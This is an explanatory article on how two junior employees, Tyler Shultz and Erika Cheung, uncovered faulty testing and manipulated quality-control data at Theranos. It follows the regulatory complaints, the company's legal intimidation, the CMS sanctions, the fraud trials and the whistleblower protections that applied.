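# The Theranos whistleblowers Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung as a model for dissent in technology companies

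## What two junior employees found at Theranos, 2013–2014

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung took full-time jobs at Theranos, a blood-testing company in Palo Alto, California, in the autumn of 2013, straight from university. Both resigned in April 2014, convinced that the company was giving patients unreliable results, and both became whistleblowers. Theranos later collapsed, and juries convicted its two leaders of fraud. People who argue about dissent in technology companies, and lately in AI companies, have since held up the pair as a model.

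### The company and its two recruits

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and dropped out of Stanford University to run it. She proposed replacing the tubes of blood that laboratories draw from a vein with a few drops from a pricked finger, and using one small machine to run any test on them. In *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (2015), the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou noted that the company's website showed her holding up a tiny vial beside a promise of "the full range of laboratory tests from a few drops of blood". By then investors valued the company at $9 billion.

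Elizabeth Holmes ran Theranos with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the president and chief operating officer. He was also her romantic partner and had guaranteed a multimillion-dollar line of credit when the company could barely make payroll, according to the *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which the U.S. Attorney's Office filed against Holmes's appeal. Prosecutors wrote that the two raised more than $800 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that Larry Ellison, Rupert Murdoch and the Walton family of Walmart all invested.

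The board members had more experience in government than in laboratories. George Shultz, secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, was a member and recruited many of the others, including former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former defense secretary William Perry. George Shultz's grandson Tyler met Holmes at his grandfather's house in 2011 and asked her for an internship, he recalled in NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'*. He finished a biology degree at Stanford and returned full-time in September 2013, joining the team that checked the accuracy of new tests before the laboratory used them on patients, according to Telecare Aware's *The Theranos Story, ch. 25*. He stayed at the company for eight months.

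Cheung had no family connection to Theranos. She told the jury at Holmes's trial that she met the company at a job fair at the University of California, Berkeley, where the queue for its booth ran out of the door, and that she felt "star struck" when Holmes interviewed her (Fox Business, *Elizabeth Holmes trial*). She started as a laboratory associate in October 2013. She first helped to check new tests, then moved to the clinical laboratory, where she ran patients' samples. She left the company after about six months.

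Managers told Cheung early on that secrecy was paramount. In law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Many ordinary companies have trade secrets, but Holmes wanted more than the usual protection. In a 2012 email to David Doyle headed *trade secret policy*, she asked for a document on "extra confidentiality procedures (even inside a given team)" for methods that the company would not patent. Under such rules, a new employee would have struggled to learn whether a fault on one bench was also occurring on the next.

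Both worked with the Edison, an analyser that Theranos had built. It could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to find a substance in the blood and are one of four main types of blood test. Theranos had promised its investors and its retail partner, the pharmacy chain Walgreens, a more versatile device called the miniLab, but never used it on a patient. The company nevertheless began testing Walgreens customers in September 2013. Prosecutors wrote that it had not by then validated any test for patients on any version of its own device. The Edison never ran more than 12 types of test. The laboratory ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which Theranos had modified to accept very small samples.

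### How a laboratory knows that a test works

A laboratory report doesn't show whether its results are right, so laboratories have to check their tests, starting with validation before a test goes into use. Staff run the test repeatedly on samples and compare the results with those of an established method or with what they already know about the samples. Validation measures precision, which is how closely repeated readings of the same blood agree. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the readings divided by their mean. Theranos had to show a coefficient below 10%, according to *Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022), a study of how the company's scientists and engineers behaved. For an infection test, validation also has to establish sensitivity, the share of infected samples that the test detects.

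Quality control then continues for as long as the test is in use. A technician runs a sample with a known value. If the reading is more than two standard deviations from that value, the machine has failed, and nobody should release patients' results from it until someone fixes the fault.

The laboratory runs both of these checks itself. In proficiency testing, an accredited outside organisation sends the laboratory samples several times a year without disclosing their values, and grades its results against those of similar laboratories. A laboratory that repeatedly fails on one test has to stop offering it, according to *Lessons learned*, an account by researchers who set up their own clinical laboratory.

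The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) make these checks compulsory in the United States and set standards for laboratory staff. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, inspects and certifies the laboratories. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared a test, the laboratory must validate it in-house before releasing any results, according to the legal article *Is the current regulatory framework for direct-to-consumer microbiome-based tests sufficient*. This rule covered the Edison. A manufacturer needs FDA approval before it sells analysers to laboratories, but Theranos kept its Edisons for itself, so it could sell tests without that approval. Patients had little protection from faulty Edison results except the company's own validation reports and quality-control records, plus an outside check a few times a year. Shultz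 worked on the validation reports, and Cheung ran the quality controls.

### What Cheung saw in the clinical laboratory

Cheung gave her fullest account under oath in 2021, when Holmes's lawyers pressed her on how little of the company she had seen. According to the summary in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, she testified that an Edison could run only one type of test for one patient at a time. Four tests for one patient would have required four machines, or four runs on one machine, whereas Holmes was describing an automated miniature laboratory to investors.

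The machines also kept failing quality control. Cheung put the failure rate at about 50% for some thyroid and testosterone tests and compared a patient's chances to a coin flip, Courthouse News reported. The comparison is a little overstated. A failed control is supposed to stop results from going out, as she agreed under cross-examination, so a 50% failure rate on controls does not mean that half of the patients received wrong results. But it gave staff little reason to trust the machines when they passed. Because of the failures, technicians recalibrated and reran samples around the clock, and some slept in their cars, Cheung testified, according to Courthouse News.

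Theranos paid employees to give blood for its experiments. Even before Cheung handled patients' samples, she noticed that whenever she ran her own blood through the Edison's vitamin D test, it showed a deficiency that conventional machines did not find.

In November 2013, a month after Cheung started the job, an order came in for a patient's vitamin D test. She ran the control first, and the Edison failed it twice. She reported the problem, and the emails reached Balwani and Holmes at once. Balwani called it "beyond unacceptable performance". Holmes asked whether a traditional machine could run the sample and how fast they could resolve the issue. The laboratory tried to use a conventional analyser, but eventually an employee from research and development deleted two data points as outliers so that the control passed, ran the patient's sample on the Edison and sent out the result. Management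 said the staff had followed the written procedure, but Cheung disputed that in court.

Cheung said that staff frequently removed two of the six data points that a run produced. KEYT reported that she called this "cherry-picking". She conceded that other laboratories sometimes discard an outlandish reading. But a laboratory that does so needs a rule, set in advance, for what counts as outlandish. Theranos had no definition of an outlier, and nobody was responsible for deciding what counted as one.

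### What Shultz saw in the validation reports

Shultz found the same practice one step earlier, in the validation reports that declared a test fit for use. When he reran tests on the same blood, the results varied widely, and Theranos routinely dropped the outlying values from these reports, according to KQED's summary of his account. McGinn writes that in some cases the company claimed a coefficient of variation below 10% when the laboratory data showed otherwise.

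In an invented example, an analyser measures one sample six times and gives 12, 22, 24, 25, 26 and 41. The mean is 25 and the standard deviation is about 9.3, so the coefficient of variation is about 37%, nearly four times the limit. Deleting the 12 and the 41 barely changes the mean, to 24.25, but it reduces the standard deviation to about 1.7 and the coefficient of variation to about 7%, so the test passes. The analyser is as erratic as before, and the next patient may still get a result as far off as the 12 or the 41. Deleting the highest and lowest readings will make almost any set of numbers look more consistent, so a laboratory has to write its rule for excluding readings before it sees the data.

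Tyler Shultz's most concrete figures concern syphilis. In one validation experiment, the Edison detected 65% of the infected samples on the first run and 80% on the second, but the validation report gave a sensitivity of 95%. No average of the two runs could produce that figure, because it is higher than both. Out of a hundred infected people, a test with 95% sensitivity misses five, one with 80% misses twenty, and one with 65% misses thirty-five.

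Holmes referred Shultz to Daniel Young, a vice-president, who told him that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results. Retesting can in principle raise a sensitivity figure, because a borderline sample may turn out positive the second time. But the higher figure would apply to patients only if the laboratory retested their blood in the same way. McGinn also quotes Young as conceding to Shultz that "sometimes Elizabeth exaggerates in an interview setting".

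Proficiency testing troubled both of them. Federal rules say that a laboratory must handle the outside samples used in this testing "in the same manner as it tests patient specimens". In early 2014 the laboratory split some of these samples and ran one half on Edisons and the other on machines bought from other companies. The results differed on tests for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Theranos was routinely running all four tests on Edisons for patients at the time, according to former employees whom Carreyrou interviewed. One employee asked which set of results to report. Balwani replied that he was "extremely irritated and frustrated by folks with no legal background taking legal positions", and added that nobody should have run the samples on Edisons. The laboratory reported the results from the other companies' machines.

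Heather King, the company's general counsel, later defended the practice to Carreyrou. She argued that the Edison was unique, so graders had no peer group to compare it with, and that preservatives in the samples could distort its results. She said Theranos therefore used "alternative assessment procedures" and had never failed proficiency testing. She may well be right about the preservatives, but a regulator could not judge the Edison from grades that Theranos earned on other companies' machines.

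### The objections inside the company

More senior people had already objected. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed the group that developed the tests, urged Holmes to delay the Walgreens launch. Gangakhedkar resigned in September 2013, after Holmes said she had made a promise to the customer and had little choice. Adam Rosendorff, the physician who directed the clinical laboratory, sent Holmes and Balwani many emails about accuracy and proficiency testing. Neither got further than Shultz and Cheung did, so the two graduates probably didn't fail merely because they were junior.

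Shultz took his concerns to Holmes in person and then to Young, and in March 2014 he described the proficiency testing to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name. On 11 April he wrote to Holmes again, complaining that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality-control checks. He said he felt "a responsibility to tell you what I see so we can work toward solutions". Holmes passed the email to Balwani. Shultz resigned after Balwani sent a reply that, according to the summary in KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016), belittled his grasp of basic mathematics and laboratory science and disparaged him for being George Shultz's grandson.

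Unlike almost any other junior employee, Tyler Shultz had a relative on the board, his grandfather George Shultz. "He didn't believe me," Tyler told NPR. Holmes had assured George Shultz that the company went "above and beyond all regulatory standards", and he took her word over his grandson's. Cheung spoke to him as well, and he brushed her off too. With no laboratory training, he could hardly judge a dispute about discarded data points himself, and he relied on reassurance from the person the complaint was about. Tyler also urged him to lead the other directors, many of them his friends, in holding Holmes to account, but he would not.

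Cheung never wrote to Holmes, because she assumed that Shultz was doing so for both of them. She broke with the company over an Edison test for hepatitis C, which the validation team had cleared although the reagents had expired and the machines were overdue for recalibration. When a patient's sample arrived, she refused to run it on the Edison. She talked to the laboratory's codirector and used a commercial kit instead, so the patient still got a result. Balwani was angry when he found out.

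In April 2014 Cheung went to see him about the quality-control failures. He asked what qualified her to raise such concerns and told her to process the samples and leave the problems to others. He had also responded with remarks about credentials when Shultz and the employee who read the regulations brought him questions about data or rules. According to McGinn, he told Cheung, "You need to tell me whether you want to work here or not." She resigned that month and, on her way out, signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), promising to keep company information confidential.

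## Complaints, press reports and legal threats, 2014–2016

### A complaint under a false name

In March 2014, while still working at Theranos, Shultz wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory, alleging that the company might have manipulated the state's proficiency-testing process. He used the name Colin Ramirez and a fake email address because he was "just terrified", he told the podcaster Guy Kawasaki in 2022. Stephanie Shulman, who directed the state's programme for evaluating clinical laboratories, replied that the practices he described would break state and federal rules. She said they sounded like "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating" and referred him to the investigations unit, Carreyrou reported.

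Balwani had told staff to leave the regulations to people with legal training, but an official whose job was to apply those regulations agreed with the junior employee. She had relied only on his description, which someone still had to check.

The state health department received a formal complaint in April 2014, the month Shultz resigned, and forwarded it to CMS. CMS inspectors did not visit the laboratory until September 2015, 17 months later. Shultz thinks his complaint got "lost in the shuffle". Meanwhile, Theranos kept testing patients and raising money. Holmes told Balwani in a November 2014 text message that she had raised $150 million from the Walmart heiress Alice Walton and more than $100 million from Murdoch, according to CBS News' *WSJ Reporter Carreyrou Heralds Former Theranos Lab Director's 'Courage'*.

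### Carreyrou's sources

Shultz and Cheung, both junior employees, did not expose Theranos on their own, although the story is often told that way. Shultz was the first to take his findings to a regulator, as NPR noted, but the first insider to help the press was Adam Rosendorff, the former laboratory director.

Rosendorff resigned in late 2014. He testified that doctors' complaints about faulty results had "reached a crescendo" that October, and that Holmes and Balwani had pressed him to defend the technology to the doctors. Some months later Carreyrou telephoned, and Rosendorff agreed to talk off the record. "I felt obligated to alert the public," he told the jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Theranos Lab Director Revealed as Key Source for WSJ Expose* (2021). After Rosendorff testified, Carreyrou called him "my first and most important source" and wrote that he could not have broken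 the story without him.

Carreyrou's first article cites four former employees without naming them. Its central finding concerned the end of 2014, eight months after Shultz and Cheung had left, so neither could confirm it first-hand and he needed other sources. At that time, Theranos offered more than 240 tests. One former senior employee told him that the laboratory ran 15 of them on the Edison (prosecutors later put the maximum at 12). It ran about 60 on conventional machines after diluting small samples, and about 130 on conventional machines with ordinary samples from a vein.

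Carreyrou told NPR that he needed Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and that the latter two were "corroborating sources, and that was absolutely critical". Theranos could have dismissed Rosendorff as a former manager shifting the blame, because he had been responsible for quality control, as Holmes's lawyers later pressed him to admit. Shultz and Cheung had worked in the laboratory on different teams, but had never run it. Shultz could also describe the New York complaint firsthand. Carreyrou quoted from Shulman's reply to it, and presumably got his copy from Shultz, since she had written it to Shultz's alias.

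Cheung, like Rosendorff, spoke only after Carreyrou got in touch. She had wondered since leaving Theranos whether her worries were unfounded, according to the Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide for employees considering speaking out. She agreed to an interview but feared that the company would identify her, because she had signed an NDA.

Carreyrou also found evidence outside the company. An Arizona doctor, Gary Betz, told him about a patient whose potassium was close to a critical level in a Theranos test and normal in another laboratory's test three days later. Heather King, the general counsel, objected that nobody should draw conclusions from "a handful of patient anecdotes". She had a fair point about error rates, which anecdotes cannot establish. In March 2016, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published better evidence, a comparison of Theranos with two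 large laboratory companies. Fortune (2016) reported that Theranos had produced 1.6 times as many abnormal results.

The timing of the disclosures probably helped spread the story of the two junior employees. Shultz went public in a Journal profile in November 2016, and SFist (2016) promptly called him the first whistleblower at Theranos. Rosendorff's part remained secret until he testified on 28 September 2021.

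### Lawyers, statements and private investigators

Holmes turned down Carreyrou's interview requests for more than five months before he published anything, and during that time Theranos put pressure on his sources. Rochelle Gibbons, the widow of a Theranos scientist, spoke to a Journal reporter and then received a lawyer's letter threatening to sue her over "false statements" and the disclosure of confidential information. Company representatives also visited some of the patients and health-care workers who had talked to the paper, and asked them to sign prepared statements that the paper had mischaracterised their comments. Two signed and one refused.

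Employees already had reason to take such threats seriously. Shultz told Kawasaki that when Theranos sued former staff, it emailed the whole company to make clear that it would sue others too. He does not blame colleagues who kept quiet, many of whom had mortgages, children or visas that depended on the job.

As a precaution, Tyler Shultz spoke to Carreyrou on a prepaid phone that he had bought with cash, according to Smith (2025), in *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal*. Theranos still suspected him within weeks. One evening in 2015, George Shultz invited his grandson to his house and asked whether he had talked to the Journal. Tyler had planned to tell the truth, but a housemate had urged him to lie until he knew what was at stake. He told his grandfather that he had not talked to the paper. The company's lawyers were waiting upstairs, and Tyler had no lawyer of his own.

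Smith writes that the lawyers had told George Shultz they wanted his grandson to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Instead, they presented Tyler with documents that would have had him retract his claims, and threatened a lawsuit if he refused. The argument became so heated that George Shultz asked them to leave. Tyler believes that if he had admitted that night to talking to Carreyrou, the lawyers would have accused him of giving away trade secrets worth billions of dollars and pushed him into signing. His denial gave him time to hire his own lawyers.

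The demands continued for months. KQED reported that Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his NDA, and pressed him to identify other employees who had talked. Its representatives also told him that he alone had supplied 80% of the Journal's information. This was almost certainly untrue, given what Carreyrou has since said about Rosendorff, but Shultz could not check it. A source who thinks the whole story depends on him has more reason to fear a lawsuit and to believe that withdrawing would stop the story.

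Private investigators followed Shultz, his family and his lawyers. Shortly after he arranged to see Carreyrou again, Theranos's lawyers let him know they were aware of it. The investigators hardly tried to hide, so he concluded that they were there mainly to frighten him. At Holmes's trial, he learned of the cheques that had paid the investigators. He recalls that someone stole a briefcase containing notes on the case from his parents' lawyer's car. He thinks the theft was very likely a coincidence, but he slept with a knife under his mattress.

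Signing would have ended the dispute. Tyler Shultz's parents had first advised him to leave the company quietly, and his family later insisted that he compromise, according to Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. He refused because he would have had to retract what he knew to be true. He also rejected the legal premise, telling the Journal that "fraud is not a trade secret."

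In November 2016 Shultz said that his refusal had cost him and his parents more than $400,000 in legal fees, and in 2022 he put the total at around $500,000. The later figure may include further bills or just be rounder. His parents told him that they would sell their house to pay for his defence but begged him not to make them do it, and they did not have to. Few 24-year-olds have parents who could have made that offer. For a year and a half, he and his grandfather communicated mainly through lawyers. Holmes attended George Shultz's 95th birthday party, but Tyler did not. George Shultz did not tell Tyler that he had been right until late 2018 or 2019, and he never apologised.

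### Cheung's complaint and the first article

Cheung also received a letter from Theranos threatening legal action. She consulted a lawyer, as her father had recommended, and the lawyer advised her to report what she had seen to federal health regulators. The threat therefore led Cheung, a frightened press source, to complain to the agency that could close the laboratory.

The complaint reached CMS in September 2015. Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015) did not name the complainant, but described a former employee's allegation that managers had told staff to keep testing patients on the company's devices despite problems with accuracy. The complaint described "major instability, precision and accuracy" problems, according to BioPharma Dive, which was quoting the Wall Street Journal. That December, another former employee complained to the FDA about a study that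 Theranos had submitted for its herpes test.

Carreyrou's first article appeared on 15 October 2015. It reported that Theranos did most of its tests on other companies' machines and described the split proficiency-testing samples and the complaint to New York. Theranos confirmed that the Edison's results for several tests had differed from those of conventional equipment. King argued that the differences came from extra experiments on left-over samples, which staff had run to "verify best practices". David Boies, the company's outside lawyer, conceded that Theranos did not yet use its device for every test and called the transition "a journey". When Carreyrou asked how the laboratory prepared its samples, King answered that the methods were trade secrets. Holmes denied the allegations on television the day the article appeared.

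### Why the inspectors came

By then CMS inspectors had already made their first visit to the laboratory in Newark, California, in September 2015. They returned in November. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, calls the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey". Theranos called it "a scheduled survey". Both descriptions have some basis. California officials, acting for CMS, normally inspect such laboratories every two years and had last inspected Theranos in December 2013, so another visit was due around the end of 2015 whatever Cheung, Shultz or Carreyrou did.

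The complaints and the press probably affected who carried out the inspection. *Order re: Motions in Limine* (2021), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on evidence for Holmes's trial, summarised her lawyers' account. They wrote that state officials usually carry out recertifications, but that CMS did this one itself, with staff from its central office, because of media attention and complaints. They added that Carreyrou may have influenced the decision. Holmes's lawyers had an interest in presenting the inspection as unusual, but they cited a document for the claim, and the claim fits the agency's own label. Any press influence before the September visit must have come mainly through Carreyrou's inquiries, since his article had not yet appeared.

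A federal team may have made a large difference. The state inspection in 2013 found three deficiencies, and the state later accepted that Theranos had corrected them. Prosecutors alleged that Balwani and others had misled the inspector into believing that the laboratory occupied a single area. Shultz also said that the company locked laboratory doors during inspections. A routine inspection had therefore already failed to uncover what Shultz and Cheung were seeing in their laboratory work at the time.

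It is unclear which complaint CMS meant. Cheung's arrived in the same month as the inspectors, who may have planned their visit before reading it, and CMS had received New York's the year before. The FDA's role is also unclear. Its inspectors visited two Theranos sites from 25 August to 16 September 2015, according to Dark Daily, a trade publication for laboratories. Holmes's lawyers told the court that this was an unannounced inspection for cause, while a prosecutor accepted that it was connected with Theranos's requests for FDA approval.

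### What CMS found

On 25 January 2016 CMS wrote to Theranos that one group of deficiencies posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Nusca (2016) reported in *Theranos Practices 'Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,' Government Says* that the company had ten days to show it had removed the danger, or it could face fines of up to $10,000 a day and suspension of its CLIA certificate. The laboratory had failed five "conditions", the more serious grade of CLIA requirement. They covered haematology (tests on blood cells and clotting), analytic systems, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff. Dark Daily (2016) pointed out that the director at the time, Sunil Dhawan, was a dermatologist.

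The jeopardy finding concerned haematology. *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reported that Theranos kept running a clotting test despite erratic quality control, and that 81 patients received results over six months. Doctors use the test to adjust doses of blood thinners. The new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, said the company had no reason to believe that the problems had affected anyone's health. The Edison could run only immunoassays, so this finding was about another machine. It showed that, as Cheung had complained, the laboratory released results when it should have stopped, but not that the Edison was inaccurate.

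The inspectors' other findings are more relevant to the Edison. Fortune, citing the 121-page inspection report, wrote that 29% of the quality-control checks on Theranos's own devices in October 2014 fell outside the company's limits. If those limits were the usual two standard deviations, a sound analyser would fail about one check in twenty. The 29% figure is lower than the 50% that Cheung gave for some thyroid and testosterone tests, but it covers all the checks on the devices in one month, half a year after she left.

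CMS also cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014. Shultz and Cheung had both left by then, so the gap covers their whole time at the company. Theranos replied with data showing that staff had run controls before that date. CMS accepted this but said the company had not explained which rules determined how many controls to run, how often to run them, or what counted as a pass.

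Theranos proposed to review the records in batches of ten controls and void patients' results wherever the coefficient of variation exceeded 30%, three times the limit for validation.

In a public statement, Theranos stressed that the jeopardy finding did not apply to the whole laboratory, or to its Arizona laboratory, which ran more than 90% of the company's tests. It also listed seven press allegations on which CMS had "issued no findings", including cheating in proficiency testing, deleting quality-control data and manipulating data to make its machines seem more accurate.

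The list was awkward for the whistleblowers because it included their main allegations. But the lack of a finding on an allegation did not necessarily clear the company. The court later noted that CMS had not set out to assess the accuracy or reliability of Theranos's technology. The inspectors also had little chance to see the Edison in use. Prosecutors said that Theranos was not using its analyser at the time of the inspection, and KQED reported in January 2016 that the company used its technology for only one test, for herpes.

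CMS faulted the laboratory's proficiency testing on conventional equipment. In one round in 2014, four of its five results for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart attacks, were unacceptable compared with those of all participants. Theranos had no peer group for its Siemens machine, and CMS wrote that the laboratory appeared to have used other groups' averages to set an inappropriate range of acceptable results. This does not prove the deception that Shultz alleged, but it undercuts King's assurance that the company had never failed.

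### The sanctions

Theranos sent CMS its plan of correction on 12 February 2016, and CMS rejected it on 18 March. The company had cited documents it did not enclose and had stated, for one problem after another, that "no patient impact is expected", without explaining how it knew. CMS concluded that the submission showed "a lack of understanding of the CLIA requirements" and proposed sanctions.

CMS imposed sanctions in July 2016, revoking the laboratory's CLIA certificate and barring Holmes and other company officials from owning or operating a laboratory for two years, Dark Daily reported. CMS then inspected the Arizona laboratory, found violations there too and imposed further sanctions. Theranos appealed against both sets of sanctions but settled before anyone ruled on the appeals. Theranos had also voided test results to correct the deficiencies, according to G2 Intelligence's *Balwani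 Loses Bid to Bar Incriminating Evidence from Fraud Trial*. Walgreens ended the partnership, and in October 2016 Theranos announced that it would close its laboratories and testing centres.

Cheung had expected to remain anonymous. That summer, lawyers in a civil suit against Theranos subpoenaed her to testify, and her name became public when the court unsealed the depositions.

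## The trial, the law and the lesson for technology workers, 2016–2023

A federal grand jury indicted Holmes and Balwani for fraud in June 2018. Judge Edward Davila presided over their separate trials in San Jose, California, and Holmes's began in August 2021. Cheung testified for the prosecution over three days that September. Tyler Shultz was on the witness list, but prosecutors never called him, and he isn't sure why. "I guess my emails just spoke for themselves," he told NPR. He went to court once, for the closing arguments, and sat in an overflow room with his hood pulled down so nobody would recognise him.

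### Cheung under cross-examination

The jury could convict Holmes only of wrongdoing that prosecutors tied to her personally. Her lawyer, Lance Wade, therefore began by showing how distant Cheung had been from her, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Cheung had spent about an hour with Holmes, when she interviewed for the job. Cheung said her bachelor's degree qualified her to run only tests of "very low complexity". According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, she also acknowledged that she had mostly run experiments and compiled data for others to analyse, and that she did not know several of the regulatory standards and company policies Wade raised.

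Wade then asked how many patient samples the company had run in November and December 2013, suggesting 10 for November and 17 for December. Cheung could not remember, Courthouse News reported. Wade wanted to show the jury that Theranos had used its analysers on few patients while it worked to improve the machines. He showed Cheung a 2014 document on improving quality control, and she said she had never seen it.

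His best point, which Cheung conceded, was that an unresolved quality-control failure stopped patients' results from going out, and that recalibrating a machine is ordinary laboratory work. By that argument, an Edison that kept failing its controls was slow and expensive but not dangerous. But this safeguard protects patients only if staff record failures honestly, and the vitamin D control passed only after an employee deleted two data points.

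Holmes's lawyers also tried to keep some of Cheung's emails from the jury as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. Davila allowed several of them, Fox Business reported. He admitted one email, sent to Holmes, only to show notice, so jurors could treat it as evidence that someone had warned her but not that the warning was correct. The email still helped the prosecution, which had to prove that Holmes knew her claims were false. A written complaint can help prove what an executive knew even if its author is too junior to prove anything about the technology.

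Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director after the CMS inspection, had the authority that Cheung lacked. He testified that the Edisons were unsuitable for clinical use and that Theranos had voided about 50,000 to 60,000 Edison tests, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Kingshuk Das*. The laboratory may have run few samples in late 2013, but it later ran a great many. Laboratories also void results that may be right but that they can no longer vouch for, so the number does not show how many patients received wrong results. Das had reached much the same judgement of the machine as Shultz and Cheung, two graduates who had left the company in 2014. In cross-examination, the defence brought out the laboratory's reforms and Holmes's support for his review.

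Wade had asked Cheung whether she knew that the laboratory director was responsible for the accuracy of tests. Lynette Sawyer, an earlier director who had worked off site, testified that she was dissatisfied with the information she received. Her account gave the jury some reason to doubt that the director's formal responsibility settled the matter.

Holmes testified in her own defence for seven days. Fox Business' *The Elizabeth Holmes trial* described how the prosecutor Robert Leach questioned her about Cheung and Shultz. After she denied retaliating against them, Leach showed her invoices for $150,000 that Theranos had paid to two private investigators to follow the pair, along with messages about discrediting them. He asked whether Cheung had been right about the Edison. Holmes would not agree, but said, "I sure as hell wish we had treated her differently ..." She called the company's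 handling of the Wall Street Journal "a disaster" and said she had appealed directly to Murdoch, who controlled the paper's parent company and had invested in Theranos.

### What the juries decided

Prosecutors dropped one of the 12 charges before they finished presenting their case, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes*. That left the jury 11 to decide, seven about investors and four about patients. On 3 January 2022 it convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them, and acquitted her of all four patient counts. It could not agree on the other three investor counts, and Judge Davila declared a mistrial on those.

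Balwani's jury reached a different result. In July 2022 it convicted him of all 12 charges against him, including conspiring to defraud patients.

Cheung and Shultz had reported a danger to patients, yet Holmes went to prison for deceiving investors. This was partly because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit, using electronic communications. In 2020 Davila removed the charges concerning doctors and patients who had paid nothing themselves, because Theranos had taken no money or property from them. The jury had to decide whether Holmes had schemed to cheat patients who paid for their tests, not whether the Edison was safe. One juror, Wayne Kaatz, later explained that jurors saw her as "one-step removed" from the patients.

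The acquittals therefore do not contradict Cheung's evidence. Evidence of failed tests also helped prosecutors show that Holmes had lied to investors about what her machines could do, although the whistleblowers had set out to protect patients rather than investors. Balwani's case was the closest the criminal courts came to agreeing with the two about the harm to patients they had reported. He had overseen the laboratory's daily work and dismissed Cheung's complaint.

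After Holmes and Balwani were convicted, Davila ordered them to pay $452,047,268 in restitution to 12 investors, according to InvestmentNews' *Federal court cuts Holmes sentence after finding no investor suffered hardship*. Patients had to seek compensation by other means. In 2017, for example, Theranos agreed with Arizona's attorney general to pay $4.65 million in refunds to customers in that state.

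Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. An appeals court upheld Holmes's convictions, sentence and restitution order in February 2025. Balwani asked the Supreme Court to review his case, arguing that the appeals court had applied the wrong test to his claim that prosecutors left false testimony by investors uncorrected (Law360, *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*). The Court declined to hear the case (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

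In March 2026 Davila reduced Holmes's sentence by a year, to 123 months, under a newer rule for first-time offenders. He wrote that the cut "does not diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes" (Hurtado and Blumberg, *Elizabeth Holmes gets a year knocked off her prison term*). She has also asked President Trump to release her early. *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) gave August 2027 as the date of her move to a halfway house. At the end of November 2026 she was still in prison, and her partner, Billy Evans, was pleading for her release (Celebitchy, *Elizabeth Holmes' partner Billy Evans pleads for her release from prison*, 2026).

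Holmes still maintains that she never lied. In the 2026 documentary *You Can See Everything*, filmed in the weeks before she went to prison, she lays out the parts of a Theranos device on a kitchen table. In *Theranos whistleblower barely recognizes Elizabeth Holmes in new documentary*, Lin (2026) reported Shultz's objections that the device was an unfinished later model that the company never used on patients, and that the film lets Holmes keep shaping her own story.

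### Which laws protected them

Holmes told the jury that she had sent lawyers after Cheung and Shultz because she was worried about trade secrets, according to the blog Prison Professors. In 2014 and 2015, the pair's legal protection from such lawyers depended largely on whom they had told. CLIA, the law that Theranos was breaking, has no provision against retaliation.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the best-known American whistleblower law for corporate fraud, hardly applied to Theranos. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other listed companies, and its ban on retaliation covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. Theranos was private and did neither. In March 2014, the month Shultz wrote to New York, the Supreme Court extended the ban to employees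 of private contractors that work for public companies. Walgreens was public, so a lawyer could have argued that the ban covered Theranos as its contractor, but lower courts have tended to limit that ruling to fraud connected with the public company. A separate provision of the Act does apply to private companies. It bans punishing someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, but it is a criminal law that only a prosecutor can enforce.

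California law gave them more protection. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids private employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. Since January 2014 it has also covered reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. Shultz's email to Holmes and Cheung's meeting with Balwani both came three months after that change. If Theranos had dismissed either of them for complaining, they would have had a good claim.

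But they resigned, and the worst pressure came a year later, when they were no longer employees. The section also exempts an employer's action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, which is what Theranos's lawyers accused them of. California has since strengthened the law, but the change would have done little for two people who had already left. From January 2024, courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and the employer has to give a legitimate reason.

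SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies because they too sell shares to investors. The SEC first enforced it in April 2015, against the engineering company KBR, and in 2023 it fined a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources. The SEC was an obvious place to report what Theranos was telling its investors, and it charged Holmes with fraud in 2018. But the rule did not protect complaints to CMS or New York's laboratory regulator, and a laboratory worker worried about a hepatitis test is unlikely to think first of the securities regulator.

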